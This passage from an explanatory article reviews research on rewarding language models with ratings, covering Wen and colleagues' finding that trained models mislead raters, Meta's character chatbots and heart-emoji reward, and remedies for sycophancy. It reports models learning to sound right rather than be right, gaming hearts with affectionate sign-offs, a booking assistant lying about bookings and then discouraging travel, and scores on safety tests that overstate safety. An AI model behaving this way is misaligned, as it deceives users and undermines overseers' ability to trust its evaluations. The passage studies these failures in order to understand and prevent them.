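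They then repeated the experiment with general preferences as the source of reward, but gave both models the full text, used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the text out deliberately, since real evaluators often lack the time or information to check an answer. Many do, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not collect new human judgements. Their results don't challenge the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. They do undermine the claim that ordinary training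 produces such models, because training can reward only sounding right if neither the model nor the rater can find out what is true.

Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users. He and his colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on ratings from users. Their doubts are about models trained on ratings from paid annotators.

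### Where ratings improved systems

Ratings from paid annotators have produced some clear successes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved chatbots that play fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared pairs of responses, and their choices supplied the main reward. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days each. Seven increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth. Over the whole project, the share of instructions the characters followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

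The developers filtered out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour either. They found data on users' own reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, and used predictions of a thumbs-up, or of whether the user would continue the conversation, only to help choose training examples. But engagement was the project's aim, and a flattering character might also be engaging. The improvement in following instructions is better evidence than engagement that the characters did what people asked.

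Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used reactions from users of Meta's general chatbot more directly. About one message in a thousand received a heart emoji, and they trained a model to predict which messages would. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave this prediction. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

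| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Clearly lower | Lower by a similar amount |

Users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so hearts probably carry some information about satisfaction. But the most visible change in the chatbot was a more positive and bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, it could also learn to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without helping anyone. The prediction model was also biased against justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

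### Remedies during training

The heart experiment directly supports limiting optimisation, since the lower weight produced about a third of the extra hearts and reduced helpfulness less. Developers can also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, as Han and colleagues did, or choose from fewer candidate answers. All these methods reduce good changes along with bad ones. They may also act too late, because Williams and colleagues sometimes saw harmful behaviour after very little training.

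A more selective approach is to penalise the known bias. In the example where the reward gave agreement an extra point, subtracting one point from every answer that agrees with a false belief would bring the rate back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement made the selected answers less sycophantic. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

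Penalties for uncertainty help against noise. Suppose one run has a rating of 3 from a single rater and another has an average rating of 2.2 from ten raters. If the errors are independent and as large as in the first example, the expected qualities are 1.5 and 2.0, so a program that allows for uncertainty will correctly pick the second run. But these penalties, like corrections for severity, don't remove a bias that all ten raters share. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, neither does quality control that relies on agreement between raters.

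Ratings given after the outcome is known should contain fewer errors from judging too early. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but its accounts include no test of this. The nearest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was well below usual when their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but still above usual when their beliefs had been.

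This comparison involves different conversations, so it doesn't show that the same people changed their minds. But it suggests that waiting helps when people come to regret what they did, and not when they still believe what the chatbot told them. For example, a traveller whose ticket doesn't exist will find out at the airport, but one whom the chatbot talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking had failed.

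Annotators have an advantage over users because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can't tailor its answers to her weaknesses. Expertise alone gives less protection. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the students who judged programs all had experience with the programming language, yet nine of the ten made more errors after the model's training. Other researchers have built models that help raters by criticising answers or writing tests, but Wen and colleagues point out that most of them did not try these tools on errors that training had made misleading. The most useful help may be to give raters the information they lack, as it was for the reward model that had never received the text.

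The best evidence supports rewards and checks that don't depend on anyone's impression. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. However, few tasks have an answer key, and a partial check can replace one harmful behaviour with another. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage people from travelling instead. To catch this, a developer would have to count how many people who asked for a ticket got one. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy test, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it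 was.
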